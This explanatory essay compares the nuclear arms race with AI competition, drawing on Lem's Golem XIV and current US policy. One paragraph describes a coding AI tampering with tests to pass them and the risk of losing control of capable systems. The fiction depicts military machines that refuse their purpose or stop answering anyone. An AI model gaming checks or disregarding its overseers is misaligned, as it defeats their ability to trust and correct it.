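# Comparing the nuclear arms race with competition in machine intelligence

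## What was the nuclear arms race, and what is the competition in AI?

An arms race is a competitive build-up of military capability in which each side reacts to what the other has, or what it believes the other has. The best-known case is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It began in 1945, when the United States built and used the first atomic bombs, and wound down around 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Since the 1950s, writers and strategists have compared it with a contest to build machines that think better than people do. In *Golem XIV*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described that contest as a third race, in strategic thought, after the races in bombs and missiles. By the 2020s, companies in the United States and China were competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The US government calls this competition a race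 that the country has to win.

James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, traces the rise of the phrase "arms race" to the late 19th century, when Britain and its European rivals competed in building warships. The phrase came back into use in the 1930s as Germany rearmed, and again in the 1950s with nuclear weapons. Lewis points out that in those earlier races an observer could see who was ahead by counting battleships or bombs, although the count did not show how well a country could use them. The American nuclear counts are official, but the Soviet ones are estimates that Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, pieced together from Russian officials' statements and American assessments.

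### The race in bombs

For four years the United States had the bomb to itself. It dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki in August 1945, and then built up its stock slowly. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition, gives 235 American warheads for that year and one Soviet warhead. (The table rests on older estimates, and its American figure for 1955 is about a quarter above the official one, so it is a better guide to the shape of the build-up than to exact numbers.)

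In January 1950, President Truman responded to the Soviet test by announcing that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. The early bombs got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which has a practical limit of several hundred kilotons. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT. A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms, and designers can add more fuel almost without limit. The first American test, in November 1952, released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet scientists tested a weapon with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

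The American stockpile then grew rapidly, from about 9,800 warheads in 1958 to about 20,400 in 1960 by the CNDP figures, while the Soviet Union had around 1,600. Many of the American warheads were short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, estimates that the United States produced some 66,500 nuclear weapons in all, of about 100 types.

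### The race in missiles

A bomber needs hours to reach its target, and the defender can try to shoot it down on the way. An intercontinental ballistic missile covers the same distance in about half an hour, and neither side had a working defence against it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union first flew such a missile over its full range. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik pass overhead, and it was clear that a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a warhead to an American city. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which turned out not to exist.

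It took time to get from a first flight to a working force. In *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, Norris, Arkin and Cochran start their table of American land-based intercontinental missiles in 1959 and the Soviet one in 1960. Their tables of submarine missiles start in 1958 for the Soviet Union and 1960 for the United States. In November 1960 the American submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles. An enemy could not find and destroy every submarine in a surprise attack, so submarines gave their owner a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Once both sides had this capability, they were in the condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction.

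The next step was to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target. The United States began to deploy such missiles in 1970, with three warheads on each Minuteman III, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. These missiles let a country multiply its long-range warheads without adding launchers.

The table below uses the country figures in Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The last column gives the total for all the countries listed in that source, including Britain, France, China and Israel.

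| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | All listed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,632 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 37,591 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 47,642 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 62,924 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 30,114 |

The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at different times. According to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), the American stockpile reached its maximum of 31,255 warheads in 1967. It then declined, with a smaller peak in the mid-1970s, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing and overtook it some time between 1975 and 1985. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. That estimate includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which probably explains part of the gap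 between its peak and the table's figure for 1985.

Other countries also built nuclear weapons, but far fewer. Kristensen and Norris estimate that more than 125,000 warheads were built between 1945 and 2013. The United States built 53 percent of them, the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent, and the seven other nuclear powers together 3 percent.

The American stockpile then fell steeply, from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 a year later, according to the Department of Energy, as the United States began to retire nearly all of its short-range weapons. Kristensen and colleagues write that the vast majority of the worldwide reduction took place in the 1990s. They estimate that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide at the start of 2026.

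### The competition in AI

Developers train today's AI systems by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through a program called a model and adjusting its internal settings, often many billions of them, until its output improves. Training a model and later running it both require *compute*, meaning chips and processing capacity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that more data and computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade. This pattern is the main reason competitors spend so heavily on chips and data centers.

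Some of the competitors are aiming at *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) or *superintelligence*. AGI means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

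Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI systems can help design AI systems. Each improved system could speed up work on the next, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents collectively estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people in the field now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

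*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Training rewards what the developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. If they reward a programming system for passing tests, for example, it may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing better code. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but developers could lose control of a system more capable than they are. Rendall and colleagues count this loss of control among the dangers of a race, along with the older dangers of losing to a rival and starting a war.

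AI companies compete with each other, and so do countries. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. These companies compete for customers, investment, chips and a fairly small pool of skilled researchers, and several say they want to build AGI. Lewis describes this as a business competition among dozens of private actors, in which revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. But company leaders also speak in terms of national rivalry. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

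Governments for the most part do not build the leading models themselves. They fund research, clear the way for power plants and data centers, buy AI systems for their armed forces and try to keep key technology from rivals. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. China, for its part, subsidises the industries in which it wants to be self-sufficient. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners name chips, robotics and AI among these industries and see global dominance in them as the aim. (The Commission is an American body with the task of watching China for security risks, and its account of Chinese aims is an American reading.)

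Each country hopes for economic growth, better weapons and a say in technical standards. The most extreme gain they hope for is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers think the first state or company to reach superintelligence could get one.

A lead in AI is harder to define. One measure is the quality of the best models. Another is compute, where the United States has an advantage because of its chip designers, above all Nvidia, and its spending on data centers. Lewis doubts that this lets one side keep the other from competing, because a country with weaker chips can link more of them together or work around the shortage with better software. By his figures, the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China's and invests almost three times as much,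 though he adds that some studies put China ahead in investment in AI start-ups. He also warns that there are so many statistics that a skilful selection can support almost any story.

On the web page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the US government claims that the United States leads in data center construction, computing hardware performance and models. It also concedes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The government treats deployment as part of the competition too. In its view, besides having the most powerful systems, Americans must put them to use, and other countries must adopt American systems and standards.

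### How the US government took up the language of racing

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report, with 32 recommendations. The first of the ten it considered most important was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program, under US Army command, that built the first atomic bombs. The commission proposed giving the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items the AI industry needs a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

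All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is well above the usual meaning of AGI and close to superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one emerging technology to the next. The Commission only advises Congress and cannot start such a program, although the article's headline attributes the proposal to Congress.

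Eight months later, on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration made the language of racing presidential policy when it released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the plan covers practical matters such as building permits, the power grid, worker training and export controls. One item, on research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them, overlaps with alignment.

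The introduction to the White House's *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance". The text annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits", while the plan's website says "economic and security benefits". The *AI Action Plan* compares this competition to the space race, which the United States won, and says that the United States and its allies must now win the race in AI. An analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities used a different comparison, telling The Hill, "It's an AI arms race". The Hill found that outside observers generally agreed with the administration about both the race and the stakes.

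On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order said the country was in a race for global technology dominance in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave "to win and stay ahead in the AI race" as one of the purposes.

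The program is narrower than the comparison suggests. Trump put it under the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and still maintains American warheads. The department is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, train models for science on it, and use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and run experiments. The secretary of energy had 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Commission had asked for a program to acquire AGI, but the order doesn't mention AGI. Funding depends on what Congress appropriates.

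His own language since then has been broader. In September 2026, during an argument over whether to regulate AI companies, he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Rendall and colleagues quote him but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

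## Where does the claim that rivalry moved from force to thought come from?

Lem's idea of a third race comes from the Foreword to *Golem XIV*, his fiction about an American military computer that outgrows its purpose. Marc E. Heine's English translation appears in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*. In the Foreword, an invented scientist recounts how the Pentagon came to want a machine that could plan strategy better than any general. Lem had apparently sketched a similar idea in a 1959 novel, and an American pulp magazine had printed a story about a giant military brain in 1948.

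### The book and its invented authors

*Golem XIV* is written as a scholarly book from the future. It consists of two lectures by a computer, with introductory texts and an afterword by fictional people. Telltale Books' *Foreword (Golem XIV)* dates the Foreword's first publication to 1973, in *Wielkość urojona*, Lem's collection of introductions to imaginary books. That volume included only the first of the two lectures. Lem completed the work in 1981, when it came out in Polish as a separate book, and the English translation from the mid-1980s contains all of it.

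Lem's *Golem XIV* (2019), a Polish edition, includes a fictional title page that names Indiana University Press as the publisher and 2047 as the year. The Foreword, dated 2027, is attributed to Irving T. Creve, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has spent years in conversation with the machine and admits to feeling gratitude and attachment towards it. An anonymous writer who speaks for the Pentagon then disputes parts of Creve's version in an Introduction. Everything the reader learns about the third race comes from these two men, who each have a side to defend.

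### How the generals come to want a thinking machine

Lem's Creve begins with history that is mostly real. In the 1950s companies, government offices and scientists used computers to process data, work that had "little in common with the processes of thought". The US Army used them for logistics. Officers kept strategy for themselves and gave the computers what Creve calls "secondary and subordinate problems". Later the computers searched out targets for nuclear attack, processed satellite observations and passed signals along a continent-wide warning network.

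People left more and more kinds of decisions to these machines, which Creve considers natural in an arms race. The machines were still better than people only in speed, but speed mattered because a defence against missiles has very little time. The slowest part of such a defence is the person who has to read the signals and decide what to do. Creve writes that man turned out to be "an element that delays the appropriate reactions".

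Next in the story, a detente and a freeze on the hydrogen-bomb race release large sums from the military budget. After the Vietnam War, the Pentagon doesn't want to give up all of this money, so it puts it into computers. Lem's first readers could recognise the situation, because Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and American troops left Vietnam in the year the Foreword appeared.

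In the story, during the 1980s, General Stewart Eagleton first formulates what is later called the "Sole-Strategist Idea". He wants a single powerful center above all the targeting computers, warning networks and missiles. It would analyse economic, military, political and social data together and continuously optimise the United States' position in the world, to guarantee American supremacy over the planet and the space around it, out past the moon. The machine would do most of this work before any war began, so it would in effect direct peacetime policy.

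Optimising something means finding the choice that scores best on some measure. A commander optimising a convoy's route can name the measure, such as hours at sea or ships lost. Eagleton wants to optimise a country's entire situation, and Creve records no measure for that. Whoever built such a machine would have to decide what counts as a good position for the United States, or leave the machine to work it out.

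Within the story, the claim that rivalry has moved from force to thought is part of the case for a weapons program. Supporters of the doctrine argue that civilisation advances as a whole and that nobody can arbitrarily leave the military out. Since bombs have stopped growing more powerful and missiles have stopped flying farther, they say, a third stage of rivalry follows, "no longer of blatant force, but of operational thought". They mean the work of a general staff, such as foreseeing what an opponent will do and choosing the best reply. Creve distances himself from part of this argument, calling the new stage "supposedly less threatening and more perfect". He adds that thought would now be mechanised as force had been.

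Liberal and pacifist critics and many scientists object, but Congress passes the necessary laws. In 1986 the government sets up the United States Intellectronical Board, which answers to the President. (Lem uses "intellectronics" for the engineering of machine intelligence.) The board hires several big private firms, including IBM, to build a prototype. The best known of the machines that follow are the Golems. Their name stands for "General Operator, Long-Range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling" and is also the name of the clay servant in Jewish legend.

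### The threshold of self-improvement

Just after 2000, the engineers start to breed the later machines as programs inside a federal computer network, instead of designing them part by part. They do this mostly at night, when few people are using the network, and sixty-five generations take barely a decade. According to the anonymous Pentagon writer, the engineers chose this method because they knew that a lesser mind could not assemble a greater one, so they set out to make an embryo that would go on developing by its own efforts.

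The Pentagon writer compares machine self-improvement to a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. Starting from a thousand splits, an average of 0.9 leaves about five after fifty steps, while 1.1 gives more than 117,000. In his view, a thinking system has a similar threshold, below which it can never improve itself and above which it keeps improving without its builders.

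This is an early picture of what AI researchers now call an intelligence explosion. The chain reaction is a different nuclear comparison from the arms race, because it concerns what happens inside a machine, whatever any rival does. The Pentagon writer also recalls how anxiously the makers of the first atomic bomb waited for its test, although they had the best theory available. He says Golem's builders knew even less about what they were about to get.

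### The Soviet machine that nobody has seen

Creve dates the start of the race to about 2020, when Golem VI takes command of the Atlantic alliance's worldwide maneuvers and defeats an imaginary enemy commanded by a staff of the finest West Point graduates. Even so, the Pentagon's planners remember the Soviet lead in space flight and rocketry, and they refuse to wait for the Soviet Union to build a better strategist. They decide to keep replacing each machine with a more capable one. Creve calls this "the third successive race between West and East".

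At this point there are no reports of similar work in the Soviet Union. The CIA and the Pentagon take this as confirmation that the Russians are building ever more powerful computers in total secrecy. Soviet scientists at international conferences deny that their country is building any such machine, but the Americans dismiss the denials as a smokescreen and suspect an attempt to stir up American taxpayers. Lem's Creve never reveals whether a Soviet machine exists.

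This is the central joke of the Foreword, and simple probability shows the error in the Pentagon's reasoning. If the Soviet Union has no machine, there will be no reports of one, leaving false rumours aside. If it has one, news of it may or may not leak. Silence is therefore at least as likely if there is no machine as if there is one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that the machine exists, and thinks a secret project would have a 60 percent chance of staying completely hidden. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate to 37.5 percent. If the project were certain to stay hidden, the estimate should remain at 50 percent. The agencies in the story become more convinced when they hear nothing, even though silence should never raise the estimate on these assumptions.

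A lack of publications can sometimes be evidence of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. But Flyorov knew that scientists had been publishing on the subject and had then stopped, whereas Creve mentions no such change in Soviet publications.

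In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) criticised a similar habit in commanders. Creve names Wiener as one of the fathers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener writes that Admiral Nelson could fight boldly because he realistically estimated how inexperienced his continental opponents were at sea. Had Nelson assumed that they would follow the best possible strategy, he would have faced a long and fairly indecisive struggle that he might have lost. Lem's Pentagon makes the assumption that Nelson avoided. It measures each Golem against the best machine the Soviet Union could conceivably have, so no victory in a war game can show that the Americans have done enough.

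The third race in the Foreword rests entirely on what the Americans believe about the Soviet Union, and it may have just one participant.

The Pentagon writer could have answered the charge. He says he could describe the geopolitical situation that led politicians and their advisers to invest so many billions, but he doesn't. He does insist that no leading politician saw the "supercomputer phase of the arms race" as preparation for attack, and that the aim was only to strengthen the country's defences. A Soviet general would have had trouble believing this, because the program was meant to guarantee American supremacy over the entire planet.

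### What $276 billion bought

Creve gives precise costs. The board has a budget of $19 billion in its first year. Later the plan for an "ultimate strategist" costs $119 billion over three years, and the Army and Navy spend another $46 billion to reorganise their high command around it. Most of the $46 billion goes into quarters for the machine under the Rocky Mountains, where some of the rock is covered in armor plate four meters thick, shaped to look like the natural slope. (The real American air defence command had moved into Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, in the 1960s.) Six more machines cost tens of billions more. Creve puts the total at $276 billion. For Lem's first readers that was a fantastic sum, about eleven times what the United States had spent on landing people on the moon.

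The figures are exact, but no one knows much about whether the machines are needed. The spending starts with money that the Pentagon wants to keep, and it survives growing opposition in Congress through what Creve calls backstage maneuvers. It never depends on a Soviet achievement. The old antagonism between the Army and the Navy also plays a part. The Navy has its own group within the project, and investigators later discover that the Army has secretly had a company build it a separate machine. When the project collapses, some prototypes are dismantled or damaged, partly because the suppliers and the government are quarrelling over money.

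Golem XIV, built to obey the President, tells its examiners that it has no interest in American supremacy. Honest Annie, an even more powerful machine, stops answering anyone. After a public scandal and a two-year inquiry, the Pentagon lends both to MIT, where Golem gives lectures.

The newspapers joke that GOLEM stands for "Government's Lamentable Expenditure of Money". In Creve's summary, the country has paid $276 billion for "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines compute with light). The joke depends on the builders' technical success. They built the mind superior to a general's that they wanted, but it was not interested in military problems.

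### An earlier version, with two machines

Lem seems to have worked out the basic argument well before 1973. Readers who quote the earlier passage in English attribute it to *The Investigation*, a detective novel set in London. Heller (2022), in *The Investigation by Stanisław Lem*, dates the Polish original to 1959 and the English translation to 1974. A novel about corpses that go missing from mortuaries is an unlikely place for a theory of the arms race, but talk of calculating machines would suit it because one of its main characters, Sciss, is a statistician who tries to explain the disappearances with numbers after ordinary police work has failed. The Ministry of National Defence's publishing house published the novel in Poland.

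In the passage, one character tells another that two states in an arms race must keep improving their weapons until the weapons reach a limit. After that, the only thing left to improve is the brains that give the orders. Nobody can perfect the human brain, so each side has to mechanise its headquarters with "electronic strategy machines".

The speaker then asks whether the growth of such machines has any limit, a question he says a man named McCatt brought to his attention. He compares them to chess computers and says that one that looks ten moves ahead will always beat one that looks only eight or nine ahead. "Always" is too strong, because a program also has to judge the positions it foresees. But the argument about size is sound for a machine that tries every possibility. A chess player typically has about thirty legal moves, so each additional turn of foresight multiplies the positions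 to examine by about thirty, and two additional turns by about nine hundred. Even a small lead in foresight therefore requires a much larger machine, and the other side then needs an even larger one.

Larger machines also store more information, and the speaker expects this to give them power. The machine will decide where to put the button that starts a war, whether to change the infantry's uniforms and how much of a certain kind of steel the country should make. It will demand the money for all this. If a parliament stops to debate the request, the other side may gain a lead, so in time the parliament loses its influence. The speaker foresees "two growing brains, one on each side of the ocean". His listener concludes that people will become pawns in an endless game between two mechanical players.

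The Foreword keeps the first half of this argument and changes the rest. Weapons again reach a limit and rivalry again moves to the quality of command. But only one of the two machines definitely exists, Congress still holds hearings, and people demand most of the money. The machines show no wish to rule. The older prediction appears in the Foreword as the thesis of a bestseller, *Cybernetics—Death Chamber of Civilization*, by an invented sociologist named Lickey, who warns that the American strategist will subjugate humanity, alone or through a secret pact with its Russian counterpart. By 1973, Lem could apparently treat something close to his own 1959 scenario as a popular scare.

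Lem was not the first to rank a thinking machine above the bomb. In October 1948 the American magazine *Amazing Stories* printed Heinrich Hauser's *The Brain* under the name Alexander Blade. The magazine introduced the gigantic machine of the title as America's greatest weapon, "greater than the Atom Bomb". Lem added an explanation of how one race would lead to the next. Weapons would reach a limit, and the budget would need a new purpose.

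### The Cold War practices behind the story

The Foreword mixes real institutions with invented ones. Creve says that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, interested the Pentagon in predicting world events through "scenarios". Analysts at RAND, above all Herman Kahn, did write scenarios in the 1950s. These were step-by-step stories of how a crisis or a war might unfold, and Kahn valued them mainly as an aid to imagination. Creve, however, calls the method a form of prediction and says that two decades later it had led to "politicomatics", an algebra of political events. Lem took a practice meant to help officers think about possible events and exaggerated it into a way of calculating future ones.

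Computerised air defence gave Lem another starting point. From 1958 the American SAGE system combined reports from many radars and helped controllers direct fighters towards incoming aircraft. MIT engineers had led its design and IBM built its computers, so Lem had some basis for using both names in his story. People still made the decisions, and the system did not plan strategy. SAGE resembles the computers in the early part of Creve's history, which have subordinate jobs, but it has little in common with Eagleton's center.

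Creve also gets some things wrong, such as calling CONELRAD the first computerised warning network. CONELRAD, which the United States introduced in 1951, was a plan to silence or retune radio stations during an attack so that Soviet bombers could not steer by their signals. Lem may have misunderstood the name himself or let his future historian misunderstand it. Either way, the Foreword is a poor source for the history of military computing.

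### What Lem himself believed

In a note about the book for Amazon, Lem separates his own opinions from Golem's. He accepts many of the machine's views about the accidental origin of human beings, though he says Golem expresses them with more emphasis and pathos. He rejects its advice that people should give up being human to become more intelligent. He says readers should take the story of how Golem parts from humanity "with tongue in cheek". Lem does not mention the arms race in the note.

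Lem's non-fiction supports some parts of the Foreword more than others. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) collects passages from *Summa Technologiae*, Lem's 1964 book on the future of technology. In *Summa*, Lem expects engineers to get intelligent machines through something like evolution, without understanding their inner workings, so the machines that breed in the federal network reflect a view he held seriously. He also denies that thinking machines will ever "revolt" against man. Golem's refusal is consistent with that, since it neither attacks its makers nor tries to govern them. The claim about operational thought has weaker support, because Lem attributes it to the doctrine's supporters, as reported by the fictional Creve.

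Some Polish scholars have been more interested in the machine than in the race that produced it. *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason Liberated: Golem XIV as an Example of the Technological Singularity") treats the book as a picture of how an ordinary computer might develop into a conscious superintelligence. Wojewoda (2025) writes that Lem predicted an intelligent machine for 2047, but that the accuracy of the date matters less than the book's questions about humanity's place in nature and the future of civilisation. The date does not fit Creve's chronology in the Foreword, where the machines break the "intelligence barrier" soon after 2000 and Golem XIV is already at MIT by 2027. The year 2047 comes from the fictional title page. Wojewoda is still right that the date matters less than the questions, because the book is a satire with several unreliable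 narrators and so a poor source of forecasts.

Lem was writing in a communist country with a censored press, where an author could mock the Pentagon far more safely than the Soviet general staff, so the absence of a Soviet machine is not praise for the Soviet Union. His private opinion of both sides was low. In *The World According to Stanislaw Lem*, Ezra Glinter quotes a coarse 1977 letter from Lem to his translator Michael Kandel and concludes that Lem saw the world as divided "between bad and even worse".

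Lem kept using the idea for years. In *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* he invented a future history in which the nuclear arms race leads to the "unhumanizing" of warfare. In his novel *Fiasco*, as EBSCO summarises it, a spaceship's crew approaches a planet that jams its own radio sources and answers none of the ship's signals. The crew explains the silence with theories about rival powers and an arms race, and never considers that the inhabitants may want to be left alone.

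## Is the competition in AI the same kind of race?

Supporters of the Pentagon's doctrine in Lem's Foreword say that rivalry moves from force to thought once weapons reach a limit, and they treat the contest in thought as another arms race. People now make both claims in earnest. The evidence of 2026 weighs against the first. The second is true of some of the competition in AI but misleading about the rest.

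### Nuclear forces in 2026

Nuclear bombs did reach a limit in explosive power. The largest ever tested was a Soviet device of about 50 megatons (equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT) in 1961, and nobody has tried to exceed it. But states kept improving their nuclear weapons in other ways. They made them more accurate, put more warheads on each missile and found new ways to get past defences. Russia is also working on range. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and claimed it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

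The world total of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they retired earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose by roughly 130 in a year to about 9,745, though part of the rise comes from a new estimate of Russian forces rather than new weapons. About 4,012 of these warheads are with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert.

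All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. The United States is replacing its land-based missile, missile submarine and heavy bomber at the same time. The new land-based missile, Sentinel, is about 81 percent over its original cost and at least four years late, so the Minuteman III, which dates from 1970, will have to stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 damaged the launch site. China went from about 600 warheads to about 620 in a year and already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

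New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and required both to declare what they had, so its expiry also deprived outside analysts of their best source of data. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more weapons in the years ahead. Russia could put more warheads on each missile, and the United States could reactivate empty launchers. In the usual pattern of an arms race, American advocates of a larger force present it as an answer to China's new deployments.

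AI is not developing separately from nuclear weapons. This weakens a reply that a supporter of Lem's doctrine could make, that weapons often last longer than the contest that produced them and that the rivalry has shifted elsewhere.

### Where AI meets force

Armed forces mostly use AI to make existing weapons work better. Kristensen and Korda report that machine learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems. As far as outsiders can tell, it does supporting jobs such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and monitoring forces. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI might help find missile submarines from tiny temperature changes or traces of their wakes. It might also help hide them, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine. In both cases, AI is useful because there are nuclear-armed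 submarines to find or hide.

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 is a more concrete example. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) for Stanford's Hoover Institution, quotes a *Financial Times* report that the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven software with Anthropic's Claude model to analyse data during operations. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate the part AI played. He also points out that striking targets at this rate quickly used up certain munitions, which the United States will need many months to replace. Faster analysis helped the Americans use their missiles, but it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran kept closed with threats, a few drone strikes and some mines.

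AI also has a large physical base. Ferguson says the limits on the race include the number of advanced chip factories, the machines that print circuits onto chips, the supply of electricity, and the electricians who can wire a data center. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced printing machines, and China cannot buy them. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. Local opposition in the United States also blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count Ferguson cites.

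Ferguson's main fear is that a contest over thinking machines could start a war over these factories. He suggests that China would not have to invade Taiwan. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to resist. To show what is at stake, he cites Anthropic, which wrote in May 2026 that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic was describing a possible future and arguing for the restrictions, but Ferguson later writes as if the United States already had that lead. Lewis, in his CEPA essay, denies that any single chokepoint exists, so he and Ferguson disagree about how much the outcome depends on Taiwan. Even so, force still matters in a contest that needs power stations, factories and shipping lanes.

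### What the money shows

The most obvious way to compare the two races is by spending. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates in *Premeditated* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. The United States spent $69.2 billion of this, more than the other eight together. For AI, Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years. The table shows these amounts per year.

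| Spending | Amount | Per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, nine states | $118.8 billion in 2025 | $118.8 billion | ICAN's estimate |
| Nuclear weapons, United States | $946 billion, 2025–34 | about $95 billion | Congressional Budget Office projection, cited by ICAN |
| Capital spending, four companies | $4–9 trillion over five years | $0.8–1.8 trillion | Ferguson's assumption |
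| All military spending, nine states | about $1.8 trillion in 2025 | about $1.8 trillion | Sum of the country figures in ICAN |

If Ferguson's assumption is right, four companies will spend between seven and fifteen times as much each year as nine governments spent on nuclear weapons in 2025. That would make building the equipment for AI a much bigger industrial effort than keeping and renewing the world's nuclear arsenals.

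The spending comparison cannot show that machine intelligence has overtaken military force. The same nine countries spent about $1.8 trillion on their armed forces, which matches the top of Ferguson's range. Nuclear weapons are also cheap for what they can do. By ICAN's figures, they account for 7 percent of American and 5 percent of Russian military spending, but this small share does not make them unimportant. Many of the companies' data centers will handle office software, online shopping and film recommendations rather than serve national rivalry.

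The nuclear figures have problems too. ICAN found no reliable public information on what China spends on nuclear weapons, so it assumed 4 percent of the country's total military budget. The 7 percent rise it reports for China therefore reflects only the rise in that budget, and doesn't show whether nuclear spending rose or fell.

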